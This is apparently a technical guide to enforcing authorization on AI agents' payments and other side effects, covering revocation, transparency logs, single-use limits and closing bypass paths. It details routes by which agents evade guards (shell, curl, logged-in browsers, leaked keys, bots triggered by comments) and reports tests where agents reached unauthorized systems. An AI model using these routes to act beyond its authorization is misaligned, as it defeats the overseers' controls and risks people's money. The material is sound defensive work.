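Raising an epoch, the version counter in each artifact, withdraws many approvals at once. If the company finds that its supplier list contained a fraudulent account all morning, it can correct the list and raise the policy epoch from 42 to 43. Guards then refuse every artifact with a policy epoch of 42 or lower, so nobody has to work out which approvals relied on the bad entry. *Operational permit-receipt gate (ORPRG)*, a patent filing that goes back to February 2026, describes a gate that applies such a rule to every permit and refuses the action if it can't establish the current epoch.

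Keys can have epochs too. In the Rust library aion_context, a long-lived master key authorizes each change from one signing key to the next, and the library rejects signatures from keys that an author has replaced or revoked. The master key can stay offline because it signs only these changes. A thief who steals the everyday signing key can't use it to authorize a new one. *Authority Documents and Scoped Authority for Agent-Action Evidence* (Schrock, 2026) describes how to introduce and replace an organization's keys through a chain of signed documents, each linked to the previous one by a hash.

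AADP checks the kill switch at the decision point, so turning it on stops new approvals immediately. But a guard that accepts signed artifacts doesn't query the decision point again, so artifacts already issued keep working until they expire. To stop those as well, a company has to send the kill switch flag to the guards.

### Revoking a single artifact

*Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts* (Schrock, 2026) defines a small signed document that revokes one receipt, policy commitment or delegation. The document identifies its target by type, identifier and action hash. If it contained only the identifier, an attacker could use a genuine revocation of a $5,000 payment to block a corrected $500 payment that the company had reissued under the same identifier.

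The verifier works out the revocation's target from the artifact it holds, never from the revocation statement. It accepts only a revoker whose key an administrator has pinned, recomputes the signed bytes itself, and rejects a statement whose effective time is missing or still in the future. A revocation is accepted only if all nine checks succeed. A payment can go ahead after a defective revocation is rejected, which may look like failing open, but accepting defective revocations would let anyone block any payment by sending the guard an unsigned note.

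A valid revocation statement never expires, because revocation is permanent. The lack of a statement is much weaker evidence, since it shows only that none has arrived, and an attacker on the network may have withheld one. Schrock therefore requires anyone who needs to know that an artifact is still good to get separate, authenticated and recent status evidence, such as a signed list of everything revoked so far.

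### A signed revocation list

OxDeAI's format for this purpose is SignedKRLV1, a signed key revocation list. OxDeAI's overview gives the name and purpose but not the fields. A list that does the job for the payment guards could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "revocation-list/v1",
  "sequence": 418,
  "issued_at": "2026-10-07T12:00:25Z",
  "valid_until": "2026-10-07T12:05:25Z",
  "revoked_keys": ["decision-key-5", "decision-key-6"],
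  "revoked_artifacts": ["7b1e60d2..."],
  "minimum_policy_epoch": 43,
  "list_key_id": "revocation-key-2",
  "signature": "pT9c..."
}
```

On receiving a new list, the guard goes through four steps:

1. Verify the signature with a pinned key that signs nothing except revocation lists.
2. Compare `sequence` with the highest number it has accepted before, and reject a lower one.
3. Check that `valid_until` has not passed.
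4. Store the list and its number durably, and use it for every artifact from then on.

The separate key in step 1 prevents someone who steals a decision key from forging the revocation list. If `decision-key-7` signed both artifacts and lists, a thief who had that key could publish list 419 without the key on it.

The sequence number prevents rollback attacks, in which an attacker serves a genuine list from before the revocation. A verification package on Socket applies the same rule to its key registry and reports `registry_rollback` if the new version number is lower than the cached one. If two lists have the same number but different contents, the guard should reject the one it received second and raise an alarm, because an honest issuer never produces such a pair.

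An attacker can block the download and leave the guard with list 417, because the sequence number doesn't show whether a newer list exists. The list's validity time limits how long this attack can last. It also limits the damage if someone restores the guard from a backup and it loses its stored number. The header of OpenSSH's key revocation list has a generation date and a version number that rises with every change, but no expiry time, so a guard using this format would have to set its own age limit.

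Ratify's verifier checks the revocation list's signature and expiry before looking anything up. If its copy is too old and it can't fetch a new one, it rejects the request with the status `revocation_unavailable`.

Lists can cover more than keys. Each entry in Clawdentity's *Revocation Model* names a revoked agent, the time and, optionally, a reason. The IETF's *Token Status List (TSL)*, which had reached the RFC Editor by June 2026, puts the status of many tokens in one list. ArdurAI's *revocation v0.1* uses TSL for agents' missions and adopts its three states: valid, invalid and suspended. Suspension suits the phone call at 12:00:20, when the company doesn't yet know whether the caller is the supplier.

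### How long a revoked artifact keeps working

A revocation takes effect when the last guard starts enforcing it, which can be well after the database records it. API Evangelist (2026) recommends measuring "Revocation Completion Time", which starts at the central revocation, instead of the revocation endpoint's response time. In one of the post's examples of failure, a second region still serves a cached "active" status.

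For a guard that relies on a signed list, the worst case follows from four quantities. Suppose the company revokes an artifact at time 0, and let

- *r* be the artifact's remaining lifetime,
- *p* the longest time until a list with the revocation comes out,
- *A* the greatest age at which guards still accept a list,
- *ε* the clock tolerance.

The last list without the revocation comes out just before time *p* at the latest. An attacker who blocks newer lists can keep a guard on that one until *p* + *A*. The artifact expires at *r* whatever happens to the lists. The guard stops accepting it at whichever moment comes first, plus the tolerance:

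*E* = min(*r*, *p* + *A*) + *ε*

With a publication delay of 5 seconds and a tolerance of 2 seconds, this gives:

| Remaining lifetime | Accepted list age | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 300 seconds | min(60, 305) + 2 = 62 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 30 seconds | min(60, 35) + 2 = 37 seconds |
| 24 hours | 300 seconds | min(86,400, 305) + 2 = 307 seconds |
| 24 hours | No list | 86,402 seconds |

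In the first row, the list does not improve the worst-case guarantee, because the artifact expires long before the guard has to replace its list. The list may still help when nobody blocks the download and the guard fetches it within seconds. To improve the guarantee for a one-minute artifact, the company would have to shorten the list's accepted age to well under a minute, and every half-minute fault in the list service would then stop all payments. For a 24-hour artifact, the list reduces the exposure from a day to about five minutes.

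A stolen signing key changes the calculation. The thief can issue a new artifact whenever the old one expires, with any amount, account and date, so *r* drops out and the exposure after revocation is

*E* = *p* + *A* + *ε* = 307 seconds.

Without a list, the exposure lasts until an administrator removes the pinned key from every guard. The thief's artifacts never pass through the decision point, so the decision point's daily budget doesn't limit them. A guard that makes one $500 payment a second could send about $153,500 in 307 seconds, and more before anyone notices the theft. A system with one-minute artifacts therefore has good reason to focus on revoking keys, as SignedKRLV1 does. The guards should also have a spending limit of their own.

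After a stolen signing key is revoked, the guard has to refuse everything the key signed, including artifacts dated before the theft. The thief can put any date in `issued_at`, so the guard can't use that field to tell genuine artifacts from forged ones.

The maximum list age a guard accepts also has to match how often it can connect. The *ORPRG* filing covers remote systems with scheduled contact windows, such as those on satellite links. If a link comes up every 90 minutes, a guard that works between contacts must accept lists up to 90 minutes old, and a stolen key stays usable there for about that long after its revocation. The filing allows a system to adapt its freshness requirement to the contact schedule, and to refuse an action when it can't meet that requirement. An individual Internet-Draft on the same design, *ORPRG Permit Receipts* (2026), makes the revocation state an explicit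 input to verification, so a programmer can't call the verification function without it.

### What an auditor can verify offline

An auditor who examines the payment a year later wants to know only whether the managers approved it. The auditor can check this with the receipt from Schrock's draft on approvals, even if the service that collected the signatures no longer exists. The receipt contains the action object, the managers' signed contexts and proof that it appears in a log.

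The log is a transparency log, a list to which the operator can add entries but from which nobody should be able to remove any. It arranges the entries in a Merkle tree, in which each hash covers the two hashes below it. With four receipts whose hashes are *L*₁ to *L*₄, the hash at the top, called the root, is

*R* = H(H(*L*₁ ‖ *L*₂) ‖ H(*L*₃ ‖ *L*₄)).

To show that the first receipt is in the tree, the operator supplies *L*₂ and H(*L*₃ ‖ *L*₄). The auditor computes *L*₁ from the receipt, combines it with these two values and compares the result with *R*. The supplied values form the inclusion path, which grows slowly with the size of the tree. For the 90,210 entries given in Schrock's sample receipt, the path has at most 17 hashes. The receipt also includes a checkpoint, signed by the operator, that states the number of entries and the root.

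The auditor needs the receipt, the log's public key, and either the managers' public keys or a trusted root for the directory that lists them. Verification then takes six steps:

1. Recompute the action hash from the action object and compare it with the one in the receipt.
2. Recompute the hash of each manager's context, and check that it commits to this action, to the policy and to a different approver each time.
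3. Verify each signature with the manager's key, and check that the key was valid when the approval service issued the context.
4. Check that the initiator is not among the approvers, that no approver appears twice, and that there are enough of them.
5. Recompute the root from the receipt and its inclusion path, compare it with the checkpoint, and verify the log's signature on the checkpoint.
6. Check that the signing and the use of the authorization both fell within the permitted time window.

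In step 5, a log with a single entry is a special case because the receipt's hash is the root and the inclusion path is empty. If a verifier accepted an empty path for a log of any size and only checked that the two hashes were equal, someone could present a checkpoint that claims 90,210 entries and repeats the receipt's hash as the root. Schrock therefore allows an empty path only if the stated tree size is exactly 1 and the entry's position, where given, is 0. The verifier has to apply this rule before it computes any hashes, and two published test cases check it.

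If all six steps succeed, the auditor knows that the enrolled keys signed this exact payment and that the log operator signed a tree containing the receipt, but not whether those keys are still good. Schrock writes, "Offline verification establishes authenticity, not currency." If the company revoked the controller's key an hour after the payment, the receipt still verifies. This is right for an audit of the past but would be wrong for a guard about to pay, and Schrock forbids implementers to describe a receipt that passes these steps as "currently valid".

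A thief with a manager's key can backdate an approval, and the signature will look the same as a genuine old one. To show that a signature existed before the theft, the auditor needs evidence from someone else, such as an outside timestamp or a log checkpoint that another party accepted at the time. If a company requires this evidence and it is missing, the result has to be "indeterminate".

### A log with two histories

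An inclusion path shows the auditor 17 hashes but not the receipts behind them, so a dishonest operator could invent those hashes and compute a matching root. More realistically, the operator could keep two trees, one for the auditor that contains the receipt for the $500 payment and one for the company's bank that omits it. The auditor and the bank would each receive a valid path and a genuinely signed checkpoint, and neither could detect the other tree from its own copy. This is called a split view, or equivocation.

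The two sides can compare checkpoints to find out whether the operator has shown them different histories. If both checkpoints cover 90,210 entries but have different roots, the two signatures prove that the operator signed two histories. If the sizes differ, the operator must supply a consistency proof, a short list of hashes showing that the larger tree begins with all the entries of the smaller one in the same order.

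Outside witnesses can make this comparison routine. Schrock recommends that they countersign checkpoints or exchange them. Before countersigning, a witness must verify the log's signature and any required consistency proof from the last checkpoint it accepted. Otherwise, any number of witnesses could sign a root that the log never produced. The witnesses also need separate administrators, keys and equipment, because witnesses run by the log operator would sign whatever the operator wanted.

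The witnesses have to do this work online, though an auditor can check their signatures offline afterwards. The witnesses can detect conflicts only between the views they receive. Their comparison doesn't show that the auditor has the latest checkpoint or that the operator logged every payment.

### Why disconnected guards can't share one use

Suppose the company has two payment guards in different cities, both accept the artifact for the $500 payment, and the connection between them is down. No rule lets them pay exactly once, however good the cryptography. Consider three situations:

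1. The agent presents the artifact only in Madrid. The Madrid guard has to accept it, or the supplier never receives a legitimate payment.
2. The agent presents it only in Oslo. The Oslo guard has to accept it for the same reason.
3. An attacker presents a copy in each city.

In the third situation, the Madrid guard has the same artifact, keys, clock and records as in the first. It has no information about Oslo, so it pays, as it did then. The Oslo guard has the same information as in the second situation, so it also pays, and the supplier receives $1,000. A better signature can't prevent this, because both copies are genuine and would pass the same checks at either guard.

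Having the guards accept at random doesn't help much either. If each guard accepts with probability *q*, independently of the other, an honest agent succeeds with probability *q* and an attacker gets two payments with probability *q*². To keep double payments to at most 1% of attacks, *q* can be at most 0.1, so the guards would refuse at least 90% of honest payments. Schrock accordingly promises single use only among executors that share one atomic record, and says an offline receipt can't prove that an independent executor hasn't used the same authorization.

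The remedies determine in advance which guard may act. The simplest is to name a single guard, say Madrid, in the audience field. That guard then needs only its own record. CapLease, by Xu and colleagues, names an executor and doesn't let a change of executor create a second authorization. Instead, the company has to update the existing record or obtain a new confirmation.

If Madrid fails, Oslo can't take over immediately, because Madrid may have paid just before it lost its connection. Waiting for the artifact to expire rules out a new payment from Madrid but doesn't show whether it already made one. The company has to obtain Madrid's records or query the payment service before it authorizes Oslo.

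For repeated spending, the company can divide a budget among the guards in advance, as with the envelopes for outages. If four guards share $2,000 a day equally, each receives $500. Each guard would then refuse a $600 payment even if nothing had been spent, and one busy guard could run out while the other three still had $1,500 between them. Moving money between guards requires a connection or waiting until an unused share expires. This method can't divide a permission to pay one invoice once, so that permission still needs a single named guard.

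If both guards eventually send their requests to the same payment service, the service can detect the duplicate by an idempotency key that both guards derive from the original authorization. The guards are then not fully disconnected, because they rely on a shared record at the payment service.

### A proof that still needed a list of nonces

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the private facts behind it. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) presents a prototype in which an agent uses such a proof to pass through a gateway. The agent proves that it holds the secret behind its public identifier, that its plan matches a given hash, and that its private attributes satisfy the policy. The proof reveals neither the attributes nor the plan to the gateway.

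This is about as much as a self-contained proof can show about a request, yet a copy of the proof is just as valid as the original. The acceptance rule therefore has two parts:

accept(*x*, *π*) = verify(*x*, *π*) and fresh(*n*, *t*, *N*)

Here *π* is the proof and *x* is the public statement, which includes the nonce *n* and the time *t*. *N* is the set of nonces that the gateway has already accepted. The mathematics covers only the first part. For the second, the gateway has to keep *N* and add each nonce after accepting it. The proof helps by binding *n* and *t*, which prevents an attacker from attaching a new nonce to an old proof.

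The researchers argue informally that the chance of a successful replay is at most the chance of breaking the proof system plus the chance that the gateway mismanages its list. If an attacker takes over the gateway, the replay protection disappears, but the links between the proof, the agent and the plan remain. Those links don't protect the payment, because an attacker who controls the gateway can let requests through without a proof. They help only another party that checks the proofs independently.

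Withdrawing a policy is also awkward in the prototype because the policy is part of the circuit, the fixed set of equations that the proof satisfies. The public statement contains no policy version, so a gateway can't compare epochs and would have to replace the circuit and its verification key. Over 20 runs, creating a proof took 352 milliseconds on average and checking it took 309, both including program startup. That is acceptable for one approval of a whole plan but slow if an agent needs approval for every tool call.

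### Revocation against execution

Even when a guard can reach every service it needs, a revocation can arrive between the guard's check of an artifact and its use. Suppose the guard looks up the artifact in the revocation database at 12:00:30.000 and finds nothing. A bookkeeper's revocation arrives at 12:00:30.010, and the guard pays at 12:00:30.020. The payment goes through even though the bookkeeper sees "revoked" on the screen.

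The two events need a common order, which they get if both must change the same record. CapLease's ledger also has a revoked state, which a slot can enter only from the issued state. Revocation and preparation therefore compete for the same slot, and whichever comes first makes the other fail:

| First change in the ledger | The guard | The bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation | Can't start the payment | Knows that no payment will follow |
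| Preparation | Goes ahead with the payment | Learns that the revocation came too late |

Xu and colleagues tested this with 282 high-risk actions. For each one, they set a thread that revoked the authorization against a thread that prepared it, 50 times in CapLease and 50 times in their plain server-side ledger:

282 × 50 × 2 = 28,200 races.

In the tests, no action started after its revocation had won the race. This is the expected result for a database that handles these updates correctly, and it supports the claim that the prototype uses its database properly. However, each race had only two threads, and both designs used a trusted ledger. The tests don't show what would happen if a company kept revocations in one region and payments in another.

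Schrock similarly requires that, in programs of linked receipts, the revocation check and the claim to execute form one atomic step. If a system can't establish whether the revocation or the claim came first, it must refuse or report an indeterminate result. It may not decide from timestamps alone, because timestamps from two machines whose clocks differ by up to two seconds can't establish the order of events ten milliseconds apart.

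A revocation that arrives too late to stop a payment must not alter the record of that payment. It applies only to future use, and the company has to recover the money by other means. A revocation may also fail to stop a payment that hasn't been sent. If the guard prepared the slot and then crashed, CapLease's usual recovery resends the request even if a revocation arrived in the meantime. To stop the payment at that stage, the company has to ask the payment service to cancel it.

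Longer actions leave more time to intervene. API Evangelist gives the examples of a background worker that finishes a privileged export after the revocation, and an open connection that keeps carrying commands. The company can still cancel queued jobs, close connections and invalidate credentials that the agent has passed on. If the export runs in batches of 1,000 customer records, the guard can require the worker to check the ledger before each batch. A revocation halfway through then can't recall the records already sent, but the worker can send at most one more batch.

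## Closing the other paths to the side effect

All the checks so far depend on the payment request reaching the guard. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) connected an authorization gateway to two agent runtimes, the programs that run a model and carry out its tool calls. When the runtimes' built-in shell, file and web tools stayed on, the model performed the sensitive action through those tools and never consulted the gateway, so the gateway's signatures and policy had no effect. In 2026, agents under test also reached outside systems they were not authorized to enter, so a company can't assume that an agent will keep to the intended route.

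### The closure condition

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, state exactly what a guard needs before anyone can claim that agents have no way around it. Let *a* be an action and *H* the environment in which the agent runs. The action is closed if

Closed(*a*, *H*) ⇔ for every *π* in AvailPaths(*H*): *π* ∼ *a* ⇒ GovernedByAuth(*π*, *a*) or Denied(*π*).

Here *π* is any path open to the agent, and *π* ∼ *a* means the path can produce an effect equivalent to that of *a*. GovernedByAuth means the system treats the path as action *a* and applies the authorization for *a*. Denied means the path doesn't work. In words, every path to the effect must either go through that authorization or be blocked.

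The definition compares effects regardless of tool names, and it requires the right check on each path. *Metis* (2026), a design for controlling software agents, warns that equivalent effects can pass through tools with different checks. For example, a shell guard may check only whether the agent is allowed to run `curl`, a program that sends web requests. An agent could then use `curl` to send a payment without any check on the payment itself. Das likewise requires that a call still need authorization when it moves from the tool dispatcher to `curl`.

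For the $500 payment, a company might find these paths:

| Path | Likely state at first | What would govern or deny it |
|---|---|---|
| The payment tool | Governed | The guard already checks it |
| A browser logged in to the bank's website | Open, because the session lets the agent submit any payment the user could make | Keep the agent's browser logged out, or have the bank require a person's confirmation of each payment |
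| A shell on a machine that holds the API key | Open, because one command can send the request | Remove the key and block direct connections |
| Another agent's credentials | Open, if the agent can read them or get the other agent to pay | Separate the credentials and put the other agent's payments through the same guard |

The condition has to hold for every payment the company wants to control. An attacker who wants $5,000 has no artifact for it and will look for a path that doesn't require one. If the company has closed 19 of 20 paths, the attacker may still be able to take everything through the twentieth.

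### Three places for the guard

The guard's position determines what an attacker has to control to get around it:

| Position of the guard | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|
| A hook in the agent's own process | Control of that process, or one tool that the hook doesn't cover |
| A gateway that alone holds the payment credential | Control of the gateway, another working credential, or a request that misleads the gateway |
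| The system of record, which makes the payment | Control of that system or of the keys and policy it trusts |

A hook is the easiest guard to install. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), a study of controls in agent frameworks, points out that a wrapper protects the tools routed through it but not any that a developer forgets to wrap. A linter, which searches source code for mistakes, can find direct calls to functions listed as having side effects. It misses calls to functions that the program selects while running, and calls inside third-party libraries. Even a complete set of wrappers fails if an attacker can run code in the same process, because that code can call the payment service directly or alter the hook.

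With a gateway, the agent may still be able to contact the payment service, but it has no credential to authenticate with. The gateway must hold the only copy of the credential, because a forgotten copy restores the bypass. The gateway must also make the payment itself. By default, Kodathala's gateway only returns a verdict and the runtime then makes the call, so a compromised runtime that had the credential could ignore a denial. In an optional mode, the gateway adds the credential to permitted calls and forwards them, which gives the protection in the second row of the table.

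The system of record is the strongest place for the guard because every route to the effect ends there. Das counts a component as the final guard only if the effect cannot happen when that component is skipped.

Schrock's draft on approvals divides deployments into similar classes:

| Enforcement class | Where the check happens | Who can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Verified execution (strong) | In the system of record, before it acts | Only someone who controls that system |
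| Gated middleware (standard) | In a layer between the agent and the credential | An operator who controls the layer's code |
| Evidence only (basic) | Nowhere; receipts serve for audit | Anyone, because actions run independently |

A gateway fits the standard class. A hook in a process that also holds the credential is harder to classify, because it doesn't really separate the agent from the credential.

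Schrock requires implementers to declare the class in each receipt and forbids them to advertise a stronger class than they have deployed. Schrock's reason is that confusing a proved protocol with an unbypassable deployment is "the most common overclaim in this category". The reference implementation doesn't yet write the class into receipts. Even when it does, the class will be the issuer's own claim, so a buyer still has to find out where the check runs.

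Most companies don't control the system of record for their bank payments. Unless the payment provider agrees to verify their artifacts, a gateway that holds the only credential is probably the best they can get. For their own databases and deployment systems, they can aim for the strong class.

### Faramesh's mandatory boundary

Fatmi argues that agents need a mandatory check at the point where a proposal becomes an effect, and calls it the Action Authorization Boundary. The argument works by elimination. Prompt filters and orchestration software act before the call, so they can influence what the agent proposes but can't stop a proposal that gets past them. Logs record the effect afterwards. Identity systems establish who may use a service, and protocols such as MCP deliver the message. None of these decides whether this particular action may run now. For every interface *e* that can cause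 a side effect, Fatmi therefore requires

*e* runs ⇔ Eval(*A*, *P*, *S*) = PERMIT,

where *A* is the action in canonical form, *P* the policy and *S* the state of the system.

This is a good argument for putting a check at the last moment, but it doesn't show that any particular company has one on every path. Fatmi calls the boundary "non-bypassable by construction" and also classifies any path around it as a violation of conformance. So if an agent finds an API key in a file and pays directly, the money leaves the account, but the guarantee formally holds because the deployment no longer conforms.

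Fatmi's own assumptions make the dependence clear. The services that carry out actions must obey the decisions, and someone must have placed the boundary correctly on all execution paths. The reasoning therefore has the form

correct protocol *and* closed paths ⇒ no unauthorized effect.

The second condition is a fact about the company's machines, networks and credentials. No amount of work on the protocol can establish it.

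The preprint is also inconsistent about whether the executor must verify requests. One passage describes this verification as an extra defense that isn't needed for correctness, while another requires executors to reject any request without a valid artifact. A company needs the stricter rule because, unless Faramesh runs as a proxy that forwards the requests, only the executor can stop a call that never went to the decision point.

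Fatmi tested bypasses on a single machine, making 10,000 direct calls to the tool and 10,000 calls through a different client library. None succeeded. But Fatmi had built the test executor to require an artifact, so the result shows only that such an executor refuses requests without one. The test could not detect a second executor that doesn't require an artifact.

The same tests include a "coverage" score, defined as one minus the share of attempts that executed without a valid artifact. The score was 0.9993 in normal operation. By that definition, seven attempts in 10,000 executed without a valid artifact, which is inconsistent with the zeros above. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberate faults and malformed requests, so the score may also count some refused attempts. It covers only attempts that the test software could observe.

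### Keeping credentials away from the agent

The most effective way to close many paths at once is to make sure the agent has no credentials for them, but common practice falls far short of this. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) found that many agent frameworks guide developers to keep API keys in unencrypted environment variables, which any program the agent starts can usually read. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes agents at a healthcare company, where an audit found credentials in shell startup files, in configuration files that every user of the machine could read, and in the agents' working folders.

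Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) write in *CapSeal* that an agent holding a key can both use and reveal it. Their design gives the key to a local broker, which makes a limited set of calls on the agent's behalf, much as SUDP's custodian does. They describe a prototype and a plan for testing it.

*Tracekit Box* (2026) shows how such a broker can work with ordinary software that expects a key:

1. The agent runs in a small virtual machine that contains only a placeholder, a string that stands for the key.
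2. The agent's software sends a request with the placeholder where the key would normally go.
3. A proxy outside the virtual machine replaces the placeholder with the real key, but only for exact hosts and in one header.
4. If the placeholder or the key appears anywhere else in traffic that the proxy reads, the proxy blocks it.
5. The proxy removes the key from the service's response before the agent sees it.

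The restriction in step 3 stops an agent from sending the placeholder to an attacker's server and having the proxy fill in the real key. Step 5 covers services that repeat parts of a request in their replies, for example in an error message.

A company that removes API keys may overlook other credentials. The survey also counts session tokens and one-time passwords that arrive by email as credentials. An agent that reads the finance department's mailbox could request a login code for the bank's website, read it and open an unauthorized session to make payments.

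### Limits on the network and isolation of the guard

Egress limits restrict where a machine may open connections. Kodathala's recommended setup puts the agent on an internal network whose only way out is the gateway, and gives it no access to the host's files. A built-in web tool can still run, but it can't reach the bank. *Stop Means Stop* favors egress limits because an operator can apply them at one point, without changing the agent framework or repeating the work after each upgrade.

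A list of permitted destinations doesn't control what the agent does there. If the agent may contact the payment service to look up an invoice's status, the network rule also lets a payment request through, and only the missing credential stops it. Agents can also leak data through tools they are permitted to use. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes a test of access limits for groups of cooperating agents. Without the limits, 38 of 45 attacked workflows leaked data, and with them, nine did. All nine leaks went through comments on code reviews, which the agents had permission to write and outsiders could read. The test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small and dated model, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. But a better model wouldn't close this route, because outsiders could still read the comments.

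The guard also needs protection. Kodathala keeps the policy, user keys and stored secrets on a separate host for which the agent has no credentials. If they were on the agent's machine, a manipulated agent with a shell might raise the payment limit or sign its own approval. A container isolates a program less strongly than a virtual machine does, because containers share the host's operating-system kernel and a flaw in that kernel affects all of them.

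Isolation also has to prevent the agent from interfering with a checked action while it runs. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a tool that reads a mailbox while the agent deletes messages from it by another route. Such interference reopens the gap between check and use. In the invoice system, an agent that can write to the supplier database could change an account number while the payment tool is looking it up.

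Finally, the payment service should reject direct calls. If the company owns the service, it can require a valid artifact or accept connections only from the authenticated gateway. With an outside provider, the company may be able to restrict the key to the gateway's network address, so that a stolen copy would not work from anywhere else.

### The confused deputy

A gateway that holds the only payment key creates a new danger, because it can pay anyone, while each caller should be able to cause only particular payments. The gateway can become a confused deputy, a program that uses its own broad rights for a caller who lacks them. For example, an agent that may only read invoices asks the gateway for a $5,000 payment. If the gateway checks only that the request is well formed, it adds its key and the bank pays.

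An attacker who compromises an agent behind the credential proxy in *Caging the Agents* can't read the keys but can still send requests to the proxy. The proxy limits the rate, destination and size of requests, but a small request to the right bank with the wrong account number would pass all three limits.

The deputy has to check whose authority is behind each request. Kodathala compared policies on nine scenarios adapted from a study in which researchers attacked live agents. A policy that checked only the tool and its arguments blocked four, and one that also checked the user's verified identity blocked all nine. In the five scenarios that the first policy missed, someone other than the agent's owner used a tool that the owner needed, such as a shell. A policy that doesn't check who is calling has to allow that tool for both people or forbid it for both. Kodathala tested his own system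 against a simpler policy that he rebuilt himself, rather than against another developer's product, so the result compares two kinds of check, not products.

Checking the user's identity doesn't stop an injected instruction that arrives during the legitimate user's session. In Kodathala's test on AgentDojo's banking tasks, a list of known payees blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, but it also blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee.

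An authorization artifact addresses both problems if the gateway uses its key only for the exact action and executor named in the artifact. The artifact derives from capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets, and Norman Hardy's 1988 essay on the confused deputy is subtitled "why capabilities might have been invented". The decision point can also be confused if it relies on the agent to identify who is making the request. Kodathala's gateway instead takes the user's identity from the latest message the user signed.

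Other agents and bots can also become deputies, so the last path in the table of payment paths doesn't require theft. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) lets agents copy untrusted text into fields such as comments, but only where the text has no effect. Suppose the company's accounting system has a bot that pays an invoice when someone writes `/pay` under it. An agent with permission to comment can then trigger a payment with the bot's rights. Closing this path requires the bot to treat the comment as an untrusted proposal and obtain an artifact for the payment.

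### How an operator can check closure

The operator should begin at the payment service, because a list that begins with the agent's official tools will miss the paths nobody intended:

1. List everything that can make the service pay, including API keys, user accounts, open sessions and other programs with access.
2. For each of these, find every copy and every agent or program that can read or use it.
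3. Trace the routes from the agent to those credentials and programs. Santos-Grueiro's checklist covers files, shells, networks, code repositories, memory, delegation to other agents, and software packages with their installation scripts.
4. Mark each route as governed, denied or open.
5. Try to make a payment on each route without authorization.

The last step is to run negative tests, which pass when the payment fails. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions quickly, recommends running them with the agent's real credentials. Each test should use a correct request, such as a one-cent payment to the company's own second account, because a malformed request could be rejected even if the route were open.

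| Negative test | Result that closure requires |
|---|---|
| Call the payment service directly from the agent's process | The service refuses |
| Repeat the call through a shell, a browser and another client library | The service refuses or the guard demands an artifact |
| Stop the guard, then let background workers retry a payment | No payment goes out |
| Ask another agent or a bot to pay | The guard demands an artifact for that payment |
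| Try to change the guard's policy or read its keys | The guard's host refuses |

Li and colleagues mapped the tools, wrappers, subprocesses and file stores that an agent could reach, ran 1,628 test cases against the map, and found 11 bypasses. None of the 220 direct attempts succeeded, so testing only direct calls would have missed every bypass. Four of 132 attempts through subprocesses succeeded, as did three of 264 that manipulated file paths. Alternate and fallback paths accounted for two each.

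The researchers withdrew the no-bypass claim from every surface with an unresolved bypass. Only 110 of the 250 mandatory requirements in their benchmark (44%) concerned actions with audited closure. Their system checked the other 140 after the action had taken effect in an isolated environment. A later check is adequate for a file the agent can correct, but too late for a bank transfer. The no-bypass claim also depends on the map being complete and doesn't cover undeclared channels.

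To find undeclared channels, the operator can compare the bank's list of payments with the guard's record of used artifacts. A payment without a matching artifact must have taken another path. The guard's log alone isn't enough, because an action that never reaches the guard leaves no entry there. Das suggests a similar measure for production, that every high-risk call have a consumed authorization. The comparison works only after the money has moved, but it can expose a path before an attacker uses it for something larger.

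A new plugin, key or agent can open a path that didn't exist during the last test, so the operator has to repeat the inventory and the tests after adding one. If a path has to stay open, *ZeroGate* recommends leaving it out of any claim about enforcement. For example, a company could state that its guard covers payments through the API, but that anyone logged in to the bank's website can still pay without it.

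## What tests and formal proofs establish

If a payment goes through during a negative test, the operator has found an open path, but a refusal shows only that the guard blocked that one attempt. A formal proof can cover every order of steps an attacker might choose, but only for steps included in its mathematical model.

### From protocol to formal model

A formal model describes a protocol as a set of states and the rules for moving between them. In Schrock's draft on approvals, an attempt to approve a payment starts as requested, may become partially approved and then approved, and ends as committed, denied or expired. The designer specifies properties that must always hold, for example that no rule leads out of a final state. A program called a model checker then tries the rules in every possible order and either finds no violation or returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that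 breaks a property.

The race between two copies of one artifact is a typical counterexample. If the model has separate rules for looking up a nonce and writing it, the checker will at some point run both lookups before either write and report a double payment. If the designer models the lookup and the write as a single rule, the race can't occur in the model, even if it can occur in the real software.

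EMILIA Protocol's *We formally verified an AI-safety protocol* (2026) describes two formal models, which the company checks after every change to its code. One uses TLA+, a language for describing how a system changes over time, and includes 26 properties. The other uses Alloy, which searches for badly formed arrangements of approvers, approvals and actions. It has 35 "facts", which the tool assumes, and 15 "assertions", which it tries to refute. Three assertions failed during development and exposed gaps in the protocol.

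The company closed those gaps by adding facts, which Alloy assumes are true, so each repair holds in practice only if the software enforces it. Alloy also searches only up to a chosen size, such as four managers and five approvals. Designers accept this limit because, as a rule of thumb, most design errors show up in small examples, but this doesn't prove that larger cases are free of errors.

### Ten verified properties and two broken variants

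Schrock's draft also reports results from Tamarin, a prover for security protocols. It assumes an attacker who can read, block, alter and inject any message but can't break the cryptography. The designer writes each property as a lemma, a formula about events and the times at which they happen. Tamarin Prover's *Property Specification* explains the notation. A lemma for the invoice might read:

```text
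lemma pay_at_most_once:
  "All a #i #j. Pay(a)@i & Pay(a)@j ==> #i = #j"
```

In words, if the payment *a* happens at time *i* and at time *j*, those are the same time.

The draft's composed model combines most of the approval machinery, including the signed challenge, the action identifier, two approvals from different people, the registry of who has authority, revocation, single use and execution. Ten properties of the model have been verified, including that execution requires all of these parts together, that the initiator can't approve its own action, and that each execution has its own act of consumption.

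Schrock also checked two deliberately unsafe variants, and Tamarin found an attack on each:

| Left out of the variant | Attack that Tamarin found |
|---|---|
| Consuming the authorization | Someone uses the same receipt twice |
| Tying the decision to one exact version of the registry | The verifier accepts an outdated or conflicting version |

In the second case, a manager who lost her authority yesterday might still approve a payment under yesterday's registry. The broken variants matter because a model can satisfy every safety property trivially. For example, if a modeling mistake made execution impossible, no unauthorized payment could happen. The two attacks show that payments do happen in these variants and that the missing checks would have stopped the attacks.

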